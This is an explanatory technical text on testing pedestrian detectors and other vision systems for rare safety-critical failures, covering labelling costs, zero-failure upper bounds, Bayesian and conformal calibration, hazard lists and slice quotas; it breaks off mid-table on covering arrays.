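# Evaluating rare safety-critical failures of vision systems from small, chosen labelled samples

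## Rare failures, labelled samples and what they are asked to show

An object detector is a program that reports which objects of certain kinds an image contains and where each one is. Automated cars use detectors to locate pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, and robots use them for tasks such as mapping and search and rescue. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from example images instead of following rules that an engineer wrote down. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that, as a result, developers have no precise specification to check such a network against and cannot check it in every situation it may meet. They therefore rely on testing. People mark the objects in a set of images, and the developers compare these marks, called labels, with the detector's reports.

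Testing that relies on people to label images works well when an error appears in one image out of ten, but poorly when the error that matters appears in one out of several thousand. A person has to look at every test image, and the money runs out before enough errors have appeared. The usefulness of the test then depends largely on which images the tester picks for labelling and what the tester can justifiably conclude from them.

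### How a detector's output is scored

For each object it reports, a detector gives a bounding box (a rectangle drawn tightly round the object), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced how two widely used designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, produce this output. The network extracts visual features from the pixels, proposes candidate boxes, adjusts their edges and scores each one. On an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN works with 1,000 candidates and RetinaNet with 163,206. The detector then discards every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold. Where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. The detector can lose a pedestrian at any of these steps, for instance when a badly placed box outscores and displaces a well-placed one.

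To score the result, the tester matches reported boxes with the boxes that people drew. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, a reported box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right shares 4,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 3,000/7,000, or 0.43. Testers typically require an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a match.

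A true box with no matching report is a miss, which the literature calls a false negative. A reported box with no true partner is a false alarm, or false positive, and so is a second report of a pedestrian who already has a match. The box that sits 20 pixels off therefore costs the detector a miss and a false alarm together, although it plainly responded to the pedestrian. Two ratios sum up the misses:

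recall = detected objects / (detected objects + missed objects)

miss rate = missed objects / (detected objects + missed objects) = 1 − recall

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which gives fewer misses and more false alarms. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 pedestrian detectors that date from about 2022. For each one, they looked for the threshold that missed the fewest of the 348 clearly visible, nearby pedestrians in a set of street scenes. Seven detectors still missed one pedestrian (0.29%) even at a threshold of 0.01. At the thresholds that kept misses this low, every detector produced at least 0.48 "ghost detections" per image, meaning boxes with no relation to any pedestrian. A car that braked for each of them would be of little use, so in practice developers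 set the threshold higher and accept some misses.

### Why misses are hard to find and labels are costly

Misses are harder to spot than false alarms, because a false alarm produces a box that a person can inspect and reject, while a miss produces no box at all. Miller and colleagues describe this as a detector "silently failing" to register an object. Confidence scores are little help, because they are attached to boxes and a missed pedestrian has none. The detector may well have generated a candidate box around the pedestrian and discarded it, but that box lies among hundreds or thousands of others that it was right to discard. Where scores do exist, they can also mislead, because a network can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues point out.

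The same asymmetry occurs in road tests. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), an early attempt to find misses automatically, test drivers notice false alarms because the car stops or swerves for an object that isn't there. But when the system misses a pedestrian on the pavement, the driver feels no change in how the car moves.

Suppose a detector reports 900 boxes over a collection of unlabelled images, and a person who checks them all confirms 810 as pedestrians. The detector's precision is 90%, but its recall is still unknown because it depends on how many pedestrians the detector missed. Recall is 810 / (810 + misses), which is 90% with 90 misses and 50% with 810. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) describes the problem in this form, with the number of missed objects as the only unknown in the formula. To learn that number, somebody has to search the parts of the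 images where the detector reported nothing.

One way to search for missed pedestrians is to use a second detector. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, using KITTI, a well-known driving dataset. They wanted to find pedestrians whom the original human labellers had overlooked or boxed badly, which they say "requires a complete review of each image". Detectors proposed places to check, and people confirmed or rejected the proposals. The method recovered hundreds of errors with little effort. However, up to 66% of the errors, depending on which pedestrians were counted, never reached the reviewers, mainly because the detectors had not proposed a box there. Pedestrians who are hard for one detector to find tend to be hard for others, so a second detector is poorly suited to finding the first one's misses.

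The remaining option is human labour, whose cost is easy to underestimate. An annotation service charges as little as 3.6 US cents per box, according to *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), and a common estimate is seven seconds of human time per box. But these figures cover only drawing a box round an object that somebody has already noticed. Testing for misses also requires paying people to search for objects, and to do so more than once.

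Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, timed the whole job while relabelling four datasets. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, three people in turn searched each image for one class of object, taking 2.7 seconds each on average. Each object then needed two rounds of box drawing or checking, at 11.6 seconds each, and eleven people voted on what the object was, which took 17.9 seconds in all. For a frame with three pedestrians, this comes to about 130 seconds (computed from the averages). A thousand such frames take some 37 hours, and a million take about 37,000 hours, or a year's work for twenty people. Fewer votes would save time, but the three searches alone would still take 2,300 hours for a million frames. Relying on a single quick search would risk missing objects, since the original Cityscapes labels lacked 11.1% of the objects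 that experts could see.

### Pool, operating conditions and critical failures

Recording images takes little effort compared with labelling them, because a test car with a camera produces images for as long as it drives. The tester therefore starts with a large set of unlabelled images, called the pool, and a label budget, which is the number of images that people can label. The budget is usually a very small fraction of the pool.

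What the pool should contain depends on the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of the ODD from the engineering association SAE. This definition, which is in common use in the car industry, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD lists permitted conditions, such as city streets at night, but not how much of the driving happens in each. The operational distribution is the mix of images that the system meets in use, with each kind of image at its real share. Two taxi fleets with the same ODD can have different operational distributions if one of them mostly works evenings, and the same detector will then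 fail at different rates in the two fleets.

A slice is a named subset of images that share a condition, such as rain or a partly hidden pedestrian at night. Some datasets include labels that can be used to define slices. In *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating automated vehicles, annotators labelled every frame with details such as the lighting, weather, type of road surface and density of vulnerable road users. Raw recordings have no such labels, so a tester who wants a slice has to rely on tags, which are generated automatically with little effort and indicate that an image probably belongs to the slice.

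Slices matter because a system can do well on average over all images while doing badly on one slice. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a large number of easy cases hides the difficult ones, and published results on pedestrian detection support this. Feifel and colleagues list the miss rates of ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 on a standard benchmark, averaged over nine threshold settings. The best detector overall missed 8.7% of pedestrians who were at least 65% visible and 32.6% of those who were less visible.

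In safety engineering, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, risk is commonly the product of exposure (how often a situation occurs) and severity (how bad the outcome would be). Standard scoring, however, gives a pedestrian on a distant pavement the same weight as one in front of the bumper. A test for safety therefore needs a definition of a critical failure, meaning an error that could lead to harm in the situation shown. Feifel and colleagues offer a simple one based on braking. They add up the distance a car covers at 30 km/h before it reacts, the distance it needs to stop on a slippery road, the length from rear axle to front and a margin of two metres, which comes to 22 metres. In their camera's images, a pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall, so they count a clearly visible pedestrian of 190 pixels or more as safety-critical. The rule is crude because it leaves out pedestrians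 who are largely hidden, including a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and a higher speed would require a longer distance. But anyone can apply it in the same way to every image, and the tester can fix it before seeing any results, which avoids the temptation to choose a definition that excludes awkward cases.

Once a critical failure has been defined, the failure rate is the share of images in the operational distribution that contain one. The miss rate is the share of objects that the detector misses. The two rates can differ widely because most images contain no pedestrian for the detector to miss.

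### A pool of a million frames

From here on, we use one invented example. A pool of 1,000,000 frames from a car's camera matches the operational distribution. In 10,000 of these frames, exactly one pedestrian is partly hidden at night, and the detector misses that pedestrian in 5% of them. Every such miss counts as a critical failure. The other 990,000 frames contain another 99 critical failures, thinly spread.

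| Frames | Number | Critical failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden pedestrian at night | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| All others | 990,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | 599 | about 0.06% |

More than four fifths of the failures are in 1% of the frames. The average does not show this, because the detector could miss every partly hidden pedestrian at night and still have no critical failures in 99% of the pool.

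The tester knows none of the failure counts and has a budget of 1,000 labels, which is a week's work for one person. If the tester labels frames drawn at random, the expected number of critical failures among them is 1,000 × 0.000599, or 0.6. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − 0.000599)^1000, or about 55%. The chance of exactly one is roughly a third, and the chance of two or more is 12%.

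### Finding, estimating and guaranteeing

Whether finding no failures is a bad result depends on what the tester wanted. An engineer who means to repair the detector wants to find as many failures, of as many different kinds, as possible per labelled image. It doesn't matter how the images were chosen, and a tip from a test driver is as good as a random draw. Someone who has to judge how much harm the system will do wants to estimate the failure rate. The choice of images then matters a great deal, because the labelled frames have to represent all the unlabelled ones. A company or authority that must decide whether the system may go on the road may want a guarantee that the failure rate is below some limit, at a stated level of confidence. This requires an argument that a detector with a failure rate above the limit would probably have produced a worse test result, but it doesn't require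 a precise estimate or even one example of failure.

Abrecht and colleagues nearly make this distinction when they ask for both trustworthy estimates of field performance and test sets that deliberately differ from the operational distribution. The pool shows why one sample rarely serves both purposes.

Suppose a perfect tag picks out the 10,000 frames with partly hidden pedestrians at night, and the tester draws all 1,000 frames to be labelled from those. The sample will contain about 50 failures, which makes it excellent for the engineer. The tester would need about 83,000 labels to collect as many by sampling at random.

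Taken at face value, the sample gives a very poor estimate of the overall failure rate, because 50 failures in 1,000 frames suggests 5%, more than eighty times the true figure. A tester who knows that the slice makes up 1% of the pool can partly correct this by multiplying the 5% by 0.01, a simple importance weight. The result, 0.05%, is the slice's contribution to the overall rate. It still leaves out the 99 failures elsewhere, because no frame outside the slice could be selected. Those failures happen to be few, but if there had been 9,900 of them, the labelled sample would have looked the same and the overall failure rate would have been about 1%. The sample therefore cannot support any guarantee about the pool as a whole, however many labels the tester adds from the same slice.

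By contrast, the random sample of 1,000 frames contains one critical failure or none in nearly nine draws out of ten. The failure rate it gives is right on average over many draws, but a single draw can only give 0, 0.1%, 0.2% and so on, never the true value of 0.06%. Random sampling does guarantee every frame the same chance of selection, including frames with kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, so a high failure rate anywhere in the pool would probably show up in the sample. If the sample contains no failures, the tester can still calculate an upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at a stated confidence. This bound has to be well above zero, because more than half of all random samples of 1,000 frames contain none of the pool's 599 critical failures.

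## What a random labelled sample can guarantee

Suppose the tester labels n randomly drawn frames and finds no critical failure. If the true failure rate is p, a single frame is free of failures with probability 1 − p, and the whole sample is with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The tester picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have exactly that probability:

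(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a random sample of n labelled frames contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/n). For 1,000 frames at 95% confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.30%. A tester who finds no failures in 1,000 random frames from the example pool can therefore only claim a limit five times as high as the true rate of 0.06%.

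When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. Assigning such a probability requires a belief about the detector formed before the test.

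The size of the pool doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand labels support the same bound for a pool of a million frames as for a pool of a billion, provided the tester draws the frames at random and independently and the labels are right. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so they carry less information than the formula assumes. The number of labels needed depends on the limit the tester wants to show. The table gives this number at 95% confidence if none of the labels reveals a failure, and the working time at 1,000 labels a week.

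| Failure rate to stay below | Labels needed, with no failures | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | a day and a half |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | three weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30 weeks |

### When the sample contains failures

A single failure doesn't make the sample worthless, but it raises the bound. The usual textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) with the observed rate in place of p, is a poor guide when failures are this few. After a clean sample it gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved the detector perfect. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, extends the reasoning above. If the tester has found k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a sample with k failures or fewer would have probability α:

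Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = α

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n frames contain the failures. When k = 0, the sum has only one term and the formula reduces to the one for a clean sample. For 1,000 labels, the results are as follows.

| Failures found | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
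| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |

An interval with both a lower and an upper limit for the failure rate splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends. One failure in 1,000 labels then gives a 95% interval from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The upper end is more than two hundred times the lower end, so the interval is close to useless as an estimate, but it is enough to guarantee, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

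### Good detectors that fail the test

A test with the number of labels given in the first table will rarely pass a bad detector, but it can often fail a good one. Suppose an authority permits a failure rate of 0.1% and asks for 2,995 labelled frames without a failure. A detector with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass with probability (1 − 0.0005)^2995, or 22%. The detector in the example pool, at 0.06%, is also within the limit but would pass only 17% of the time. To pass four times out of five, a detector would need a failure rate of about 0.0075%, a thirteenth of the permitted rate.

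The power of a test is the probability that a detector which deserves to pass does so. The tester can raise it by labelling more frames and tolerating some failures. For each permitted number of failures, the binomial formula gives the sample size at which a detector exactly at the 0.1% limit has only a 5% chance of passing. The formula also gives the chance that a better detector passes at that sample size.

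| Failures permitted | Labels (approx.) | Passes if the rate is 0.05% | Passes if the rate is 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 17% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 22% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 32% |
| 6 | 11,840 | 62% | 44% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | 62% |

The smallest plan that passes the 0.05% detector at least 80% of the time has about 19,440 labels and permits 12 failures. (With about 18,200 labels and 11 permitted failures, the detector passes just over 79% of the time.) In a sample of 19,440, a detector at the limit would average about 19 failures and one at half the limit about 10, a large enough difference to tell them apart most of the time. This plan needs six and a half times as many labels as the zero-failure test.

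The tester has to choose a row before labelling begins. If a developer runs the zero-failure test, finds a failure, and starts again with 2,995 fresh frames, a detector at the limit gets two 5% chances of passing, or almost 10% overall.

### Estimating recall when pedestrians are rare

A random sample that bounds the overall failure rate can contain very few frames from a single slice. In 1,000 random frames from the example pool, about ten show a partly hidden pedestrian at night. The detector has a 60% chance of finding all ten. Even if it does, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such pedestrians is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

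Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work out how many labels random sampling takes when the thing to detect is rare, as an argument for the adaptive sampling that they go on to propose. Let G be the recall, ε the share of frames that contain the object, and w the precision that the tester wants. Among N random frames, only about Nε contain the object. Each of those objects has a probability G of detection, so the variance of the observed recall is roughly G(1 − G)/(Nε). Setting this equal to w² and solving for N gives

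N = G(1 − G) / (w²ε)

The slice in the example has a recall of 0.95 and makes up 1% of the pool. For a precision of one percentage point, the tester needs 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.01² × 0.01) = 47,500 frames, which is nearly a year's work. Of these, 475 contain a partly hidden pedestrian at night, and the other 47,025 contribute nothing to the estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein show that ε drops out of the formula when the tester is estimating plain accuracy, the share of all frames the system gets right. At 95% accuracy, 475 random frames would give the same precision.

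Labelling 47,500 frames only reduces the standard error w, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, to one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval that extends one percentage point to either side needs 1.96², or 3.84, times as many frames, about 182,000, which is almost a fifth of the pool. The formula also relies on a large-sample approximation, so the exact binomial interval is safer when there are only a handful of relevant frames.

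### What prior knowledge can add

None of these calculations uses what the tester already knew, which may seem wasteful to a developer who has tested three earlier versions of a detector. Bayesian inference can use such knowledge. The tester first expresses their opinion about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior. The test result then shifts this distribution towards the failure rates that make the result likely. The shifted distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Most people wrongly think the classical bound gives this probability.

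An indifferent prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, hardly changes the number of labels needed. Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% probability takes 2,994 clean labels, one fewer than before. A more favourable prior can reduce the number much further. If the assessor decides that earlier tests were worth as much as 2,000 clean frames, 994 new ones are enough. But the assessor has then assumed two thirds of the evidence, and if the new version of the detector has a fault that the old versions lacked, those 2,000 frames should not have been counted.

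Plentiful data soon outweighs a questionable prior, but a sample with few or no failures doesn't contain enough data to do this. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that the conclusions then depend heavily on details of the prior for which the assessor may have no evidence. Its remedy is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". Many priors fit that statement, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how the assessor searches through all of them and reports the most pessimistic result.

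Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive what the most pessimistic prior looks like. Say the assessor has confidence a that the failure rate is at most t, and wants to show that it is below a higher limit b. In the worst case, a good detector is only just good, with a rate of exactly t, while a bad one is only just bad, with a rate a hair above b. This makes the two as hard to tell apart as the assessor's stated belief allows. After n frames without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit b is at least

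a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

With t at 0.01% and b at 0.1%, the number of clean labels needed to reach 95% works out as follows.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 215 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that, with fairly high prior confidence, this method could reduce the required testing of automated vehicles to a feasible level. The table supports this, but it also shows that the saving comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no labels because they have already assumed the conclusion, while one who starts at 50% needs more labels than the classical test requires. The requirement changes by a factor of eight between 80% and 94%, and two reasonable experts could easily differ by that much.

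Salako and Muhammad list evidence that could justify a particular starting value: independent test results, robustness analyses, a rigorous development process and experience with comparable systems. Since this evidence may not determine a single number, they recommend repeating the calculation with other values that an assessor could defend. This seems the minimum for rare failures of a neural detector, because the first doubt about such a detector is whether good results in ordinary conditions are any evidence of how it performs in unusual ones.

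A single failure during the test can also undo the gain. Suppose the assessor who started at 90% and reached 95% after 830 clean frames has also ruled out failure rates below one in a million. If the next frame contains a critical failure, their worst-case confidence falls to 2%. The most pessimistic prior is now one in which a good detector almost never fails, so the failure is very strong evidence that the detector is bad.

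The confidence that remains after a failure can depend on how precisely the failure was recorded. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving and can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred can regain the lost confidence through further error-free operation. But if the record shows which kind of error it was, and the assessor has set a minimum probability only for the two kinds combined, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of error-free operation restores it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor never makes that kind of error. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence for a separate minimum for each kind. Vague records therefore make a system look better than detailed ones would, even in an analysis designed to be cautious.

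### Using the sample to set the threshold

So far the tester has only evaluated the detector at a fixed confidence threshold. The tester can also use the same labels to choose the threshold, in order to reach a target miss rate. This is called calibration, and the best-known procedure with a guarantee for miss rates is conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

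For each labelled image i, let L_i be the share of its objects that the detector misses at a given threshold. As the tester lowers the threshold, L_i can fall but should never rise. The tester chooses the highest threshold at which

(L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

With 1,000 images of one pedestrian each and a target miss rate of 5%, the tester lowers the threshold until the detector misses at most 49 pedestrians. The expected miss rate on the next image is then at most 5%, regardless of the detector's design or how poor its confidence scores are.

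The proof starts by grouping the next image with the n labelled ones. If all of them come from the same source in random order, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the last. So if the average miss rate over all n + 1 is within the target, the expected miss rate on the last one is too. The tester can't see the last image yet, so the rule adds 1 to the sum, which assumes that the detector will miss everything in that image. If the detector does better, the threshold is lower than necessary, which doesn't raise the miss rate.

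The added 1 also limits what a small sample can certify. Even if the detector misses nothing in any of the n images, the left side is still 1/(n + 1), so no threshold can satisfy the condition for a target below that value. With 1,000 labels, the lowest average miss rate the rule can certify is about 0.1%, and a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 labels.

The conformal guarantee gives a lower figure than the 0.3% upper bound that a clean sample of 1,000 supports, but it is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 images with one pedestrian each and sets the threshold at the lowest score any of those pedestrians received. Over many repetitions, the true miss rate averages 0.1%, but it is higher than that in 37% of them and above 0.3% in 5%. A carmaker calibrates once and sells many cars with the resulting threshold, so a low average over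 other samples does little to help if its own sample produced a poor one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a target of 10% missed pixels, and checked it on 781 other images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A miss rate of 11% on a single split was therefore not unusual, although part of the spread comes from checking on only 781 images.

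A tester who wants assurance about the one sample they have can calibrate more strictly. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), a paper on controlling the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm, describes an earlier method for doing this, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. It ranks the scores of labelled examples of one class and uses the ranking to pick a threshold that keeps the error on that class below a chosen level with high probability. For a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the smallest sample is 299 positive examples, with the threshold at their lowest score. The zero-failure test requires the same number, because both calculations rely on 0.99^299 being just under 5%. All 299 images have to contain the object, so if such images make up 1% of the pool, the tester has to label about 30,000 random frames to collect them.

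### Calibration on a walking robot

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used the stricter kind of guarantee for a four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of chairs. Their detector draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles, and they calibrated a safety margin around the boxes instead of the detector's confidence threshold. In each of about 400 calibration environments, they recorded how far the boxes had to grow to cover every obstacle completely, taking the worst case over many viewpoints. They used the worst case because a robot with wider margins walks a different path and sees the chairs from new angles, so an average over the viewpoints of the old path would no longer apply.

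The target was safe navigation in 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence that a margin calibrated on the sample would achieve it. With 400 rooms, that confidence requires a margin that is too small in only about 11% of them, rather than 15% (computed from the binomial distribution). The resulting margin was 0.73 metres. The robot could still move about because it combined the enlarged boxes from successive viewpoints and treated only their overlap as occupied.

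In 30 trials with physical chair arrangements, the robot avoided collisions 90% of the time. With a margin of only 0.02 metres, calibrated on the average viewpoint, it hit a chair in half of the trials. The comparison is convincing, but 30 trials are too few to check the 85% target, because three collisions in 30 are compatible with a collision rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence. The guarantee comes from calibration in simulated rooms and covers only stationary obstacles.

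An 85% target is also too low to address rare failures. To cover 99.9% of rooms at the same 99% confidence, the tester would need at least 4,603 calibration rooms and a margin large enough for the worst of them. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), a later paper on robot navigation, uses the same form of guarantee because the coverage achieved with a small calibration set can differ from the nominal level.

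### The price in false alarms

The basic rule does not limit how many false alarms a calibrated threshold lets through. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrated two detectors on 2,500 everyday photographs. At a target of 2%, one detector kept between 19 and 26 boxes per image, depending on how strictly the rule counted shortfalls. Their threshold step also compared only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so three boxes on lampposts would make up for three missed pedestrians. A separate step has to deal with where the boxes are.

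*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduces false positives by training the network to account for the later calibration. On polyp images, this lowered the false positive rate by 23–42% on average while keeping the expected miss rate on target. Guaranteeing a low share of false alarms directly is harder, because that share can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, and the proof above requires a quantity that changes in only one direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to quantities that can do both.

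Andéol and colleagues count images without any objects as having no misses, which is reasonable for photographs that nearly all show something. In the example pool, however, missing partly hidden pedestrians at night could raise this average by at most one percentage point. A tester who cares about those pedestrians has to calibrate on frames that contain them, and n then counts only those frames.

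The same applies to weather and light. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated a detector on traffic images to miss at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand together, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. With separate thresholds, it stayed within the target in all four conditions, at 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, a detector calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to act on. Each condition also needs its own labels, and the limit of 1/(n + 1) applies to each condition separately.

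## Choosing test images by hazard and operating condition

A tester who wants separate results for fog, night or partly hidden pedestrians needs enough labelled frames from each condition, and random sampling rarely supplies them. The tester can instead choose frames by condition. They list what could make the detector fail, define a slice of the data for each item and tag the frames in the pool that belong to each slice. They then set a quota for each slice, label that many frames and report each slice's results separately.

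### Listing the hazards

The list should contain circumstances that expose a weakness in the detector. The safety standard ISO 21448 calls these circumstances triggering conditions. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. A network not trained on such signs may fail to recognise it, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, no harm follows.

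Engineers can collect triggering conditions from accident reports and their own experience, but they tend to list what they already worry about. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to collect these conditions systematically for computer vision. It adapts the Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), an established method for finding risks in complex systems such as chemical plants. Analysts divide a system into parts, describe each part by its parameters, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm could follow. For example, "light source, intensity, more" means a lamp that shines more strongly than expected, which can overexpose whatever it lights. The guide word "part of" can mean that one object partly covers another.

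The team traced light from its sources, through the air and off objects, into the camera, and then traced the image data through the algorithm. They divided this path into seven parts with 52 parameters in total, and paired each parameter with each of 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. At least three authors worked through each part. After a year they had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

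To see how well existing test images covered the list, they used stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, as an example. Six experts judged 552 entries irrelevant to the task and another 106 impossible to check from the images alone. Of the remaining 289 hazards, KITTI contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. Two editions of Middlebury, a popular set of indoor scenes, contained 57 and 34.

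The hazards made the task harder. The share of pixels that six stereo algorithms got wrong was between 1.05 and 2.23 times as high in the image areas that the experts had marked as in the images overall. Areas of the same size at random positions were about as easy as the whole image. The KITTI figures are the least reliable, because reflections and dark surfaces also disturb the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much each hazard matters to a present-day pedestrian detector.

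The list has since grown. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) starts from 1,470 entries and keeps 954 that concern the image and could lead to a hazard. No such list can be complete, because the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which older datasets lack and which a detector would probably classify as pedestrians. An earlier paper, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), recommends HAZOP for finding targeted test cases but also recommends randomly collected field data. A tester can follow this advice by reserving part of the label budget for random frames from the whole pool.

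### Slices, tags and quotas

A hazard such as "poor visibility" is too vague to serve as a slice, because two people would sort the same frames differently. The tester has to set measurable limits, such as how much of the pedestrian is hidden or how dark the scene is. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends translating loose categories into measurable ones, such as times of day into ranges of light intensity, and then dividing each range into bins. Bins that are too wide can hide a dangerous gap. If one bin holds every pedestrian who is between 10% and 90% hidden, a test set can fill it with people behind low walls and include no child who is barely visible behind a van.

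The tags that find candidate frames can be simple. The camera's clock is enough to find most night frames, and average pixel brightness helps with tunnels. Partly hidden pedestrians are harder to tag, and a tag that relies on the detector's own boxes can leave out the frames where the detector missed the pedestrian. In the example pool, such a tag can mark 9,500 of the 10,000 frames with a partly hidden pedestrian at night, but none of the 500 failures. The tester could label 1,000 of the tagged frames, find no misses and calculate an upper bound of 0.30% on the miss rate, although the true rate is 5%.

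A tag from an independent source avoids this trap but is still sometimes wrong. Suppose a slice contains 10,000 frames, and the tag marks 8,000 of them along with 12,000 frames from outside the slice. The tester then has to look at about 750 tagged frames to find 300 that belong to the slice. The result applies only to the tagged part of the slice. If the detector missed every pedestrian in the 2,000 untagged slice frames, the miss rate for the slice would be at least 20%, and the tester could not discover this from the labelled sample.

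The quota depends on what the tester wants to claim about the slice. A sample of 299 frames with no failures supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, whether the slice makes up a tenth of the pool or a thousandth. If the tag were perfect, 300 frames of partly hidden pedestrians at night would contain about 15 misses, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in ten million. The tester has to draw these frames at random within the slice, since hand-picked frames would reflect the tester's preferences rather than the slice. A report then gives the number of frames, failures and upper bound for each slice, and names any slice that had too few frames in the pool. Calculating an overall failure rate from these results also requires each slice's share of the operational distribution.

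### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows a neural detector's output for four versions of one scene with a car and a pedestrian. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers changed from blue to white, the detector no longer detected the car. When the type of car changed as well, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Testing each property separately might have missed these failures.

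Conditions soon produce too many combinations to test. Ten conditions that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and six conditions with five bins each have 15,625. A covering array is a shorter list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t conditions, where t is the array's strength. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) formally defines it as an array with N rows (tests), k columns (conditions) and v possible values per column, in which any t columns contain each of the v^t combinations in at least one row.

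The following array has strength two. It needs five frames, while testing all combinations of the four conditions would take 16.

| Frame | Time | Pedestrian | Clothing | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | night | partly hidden | dark | wet |
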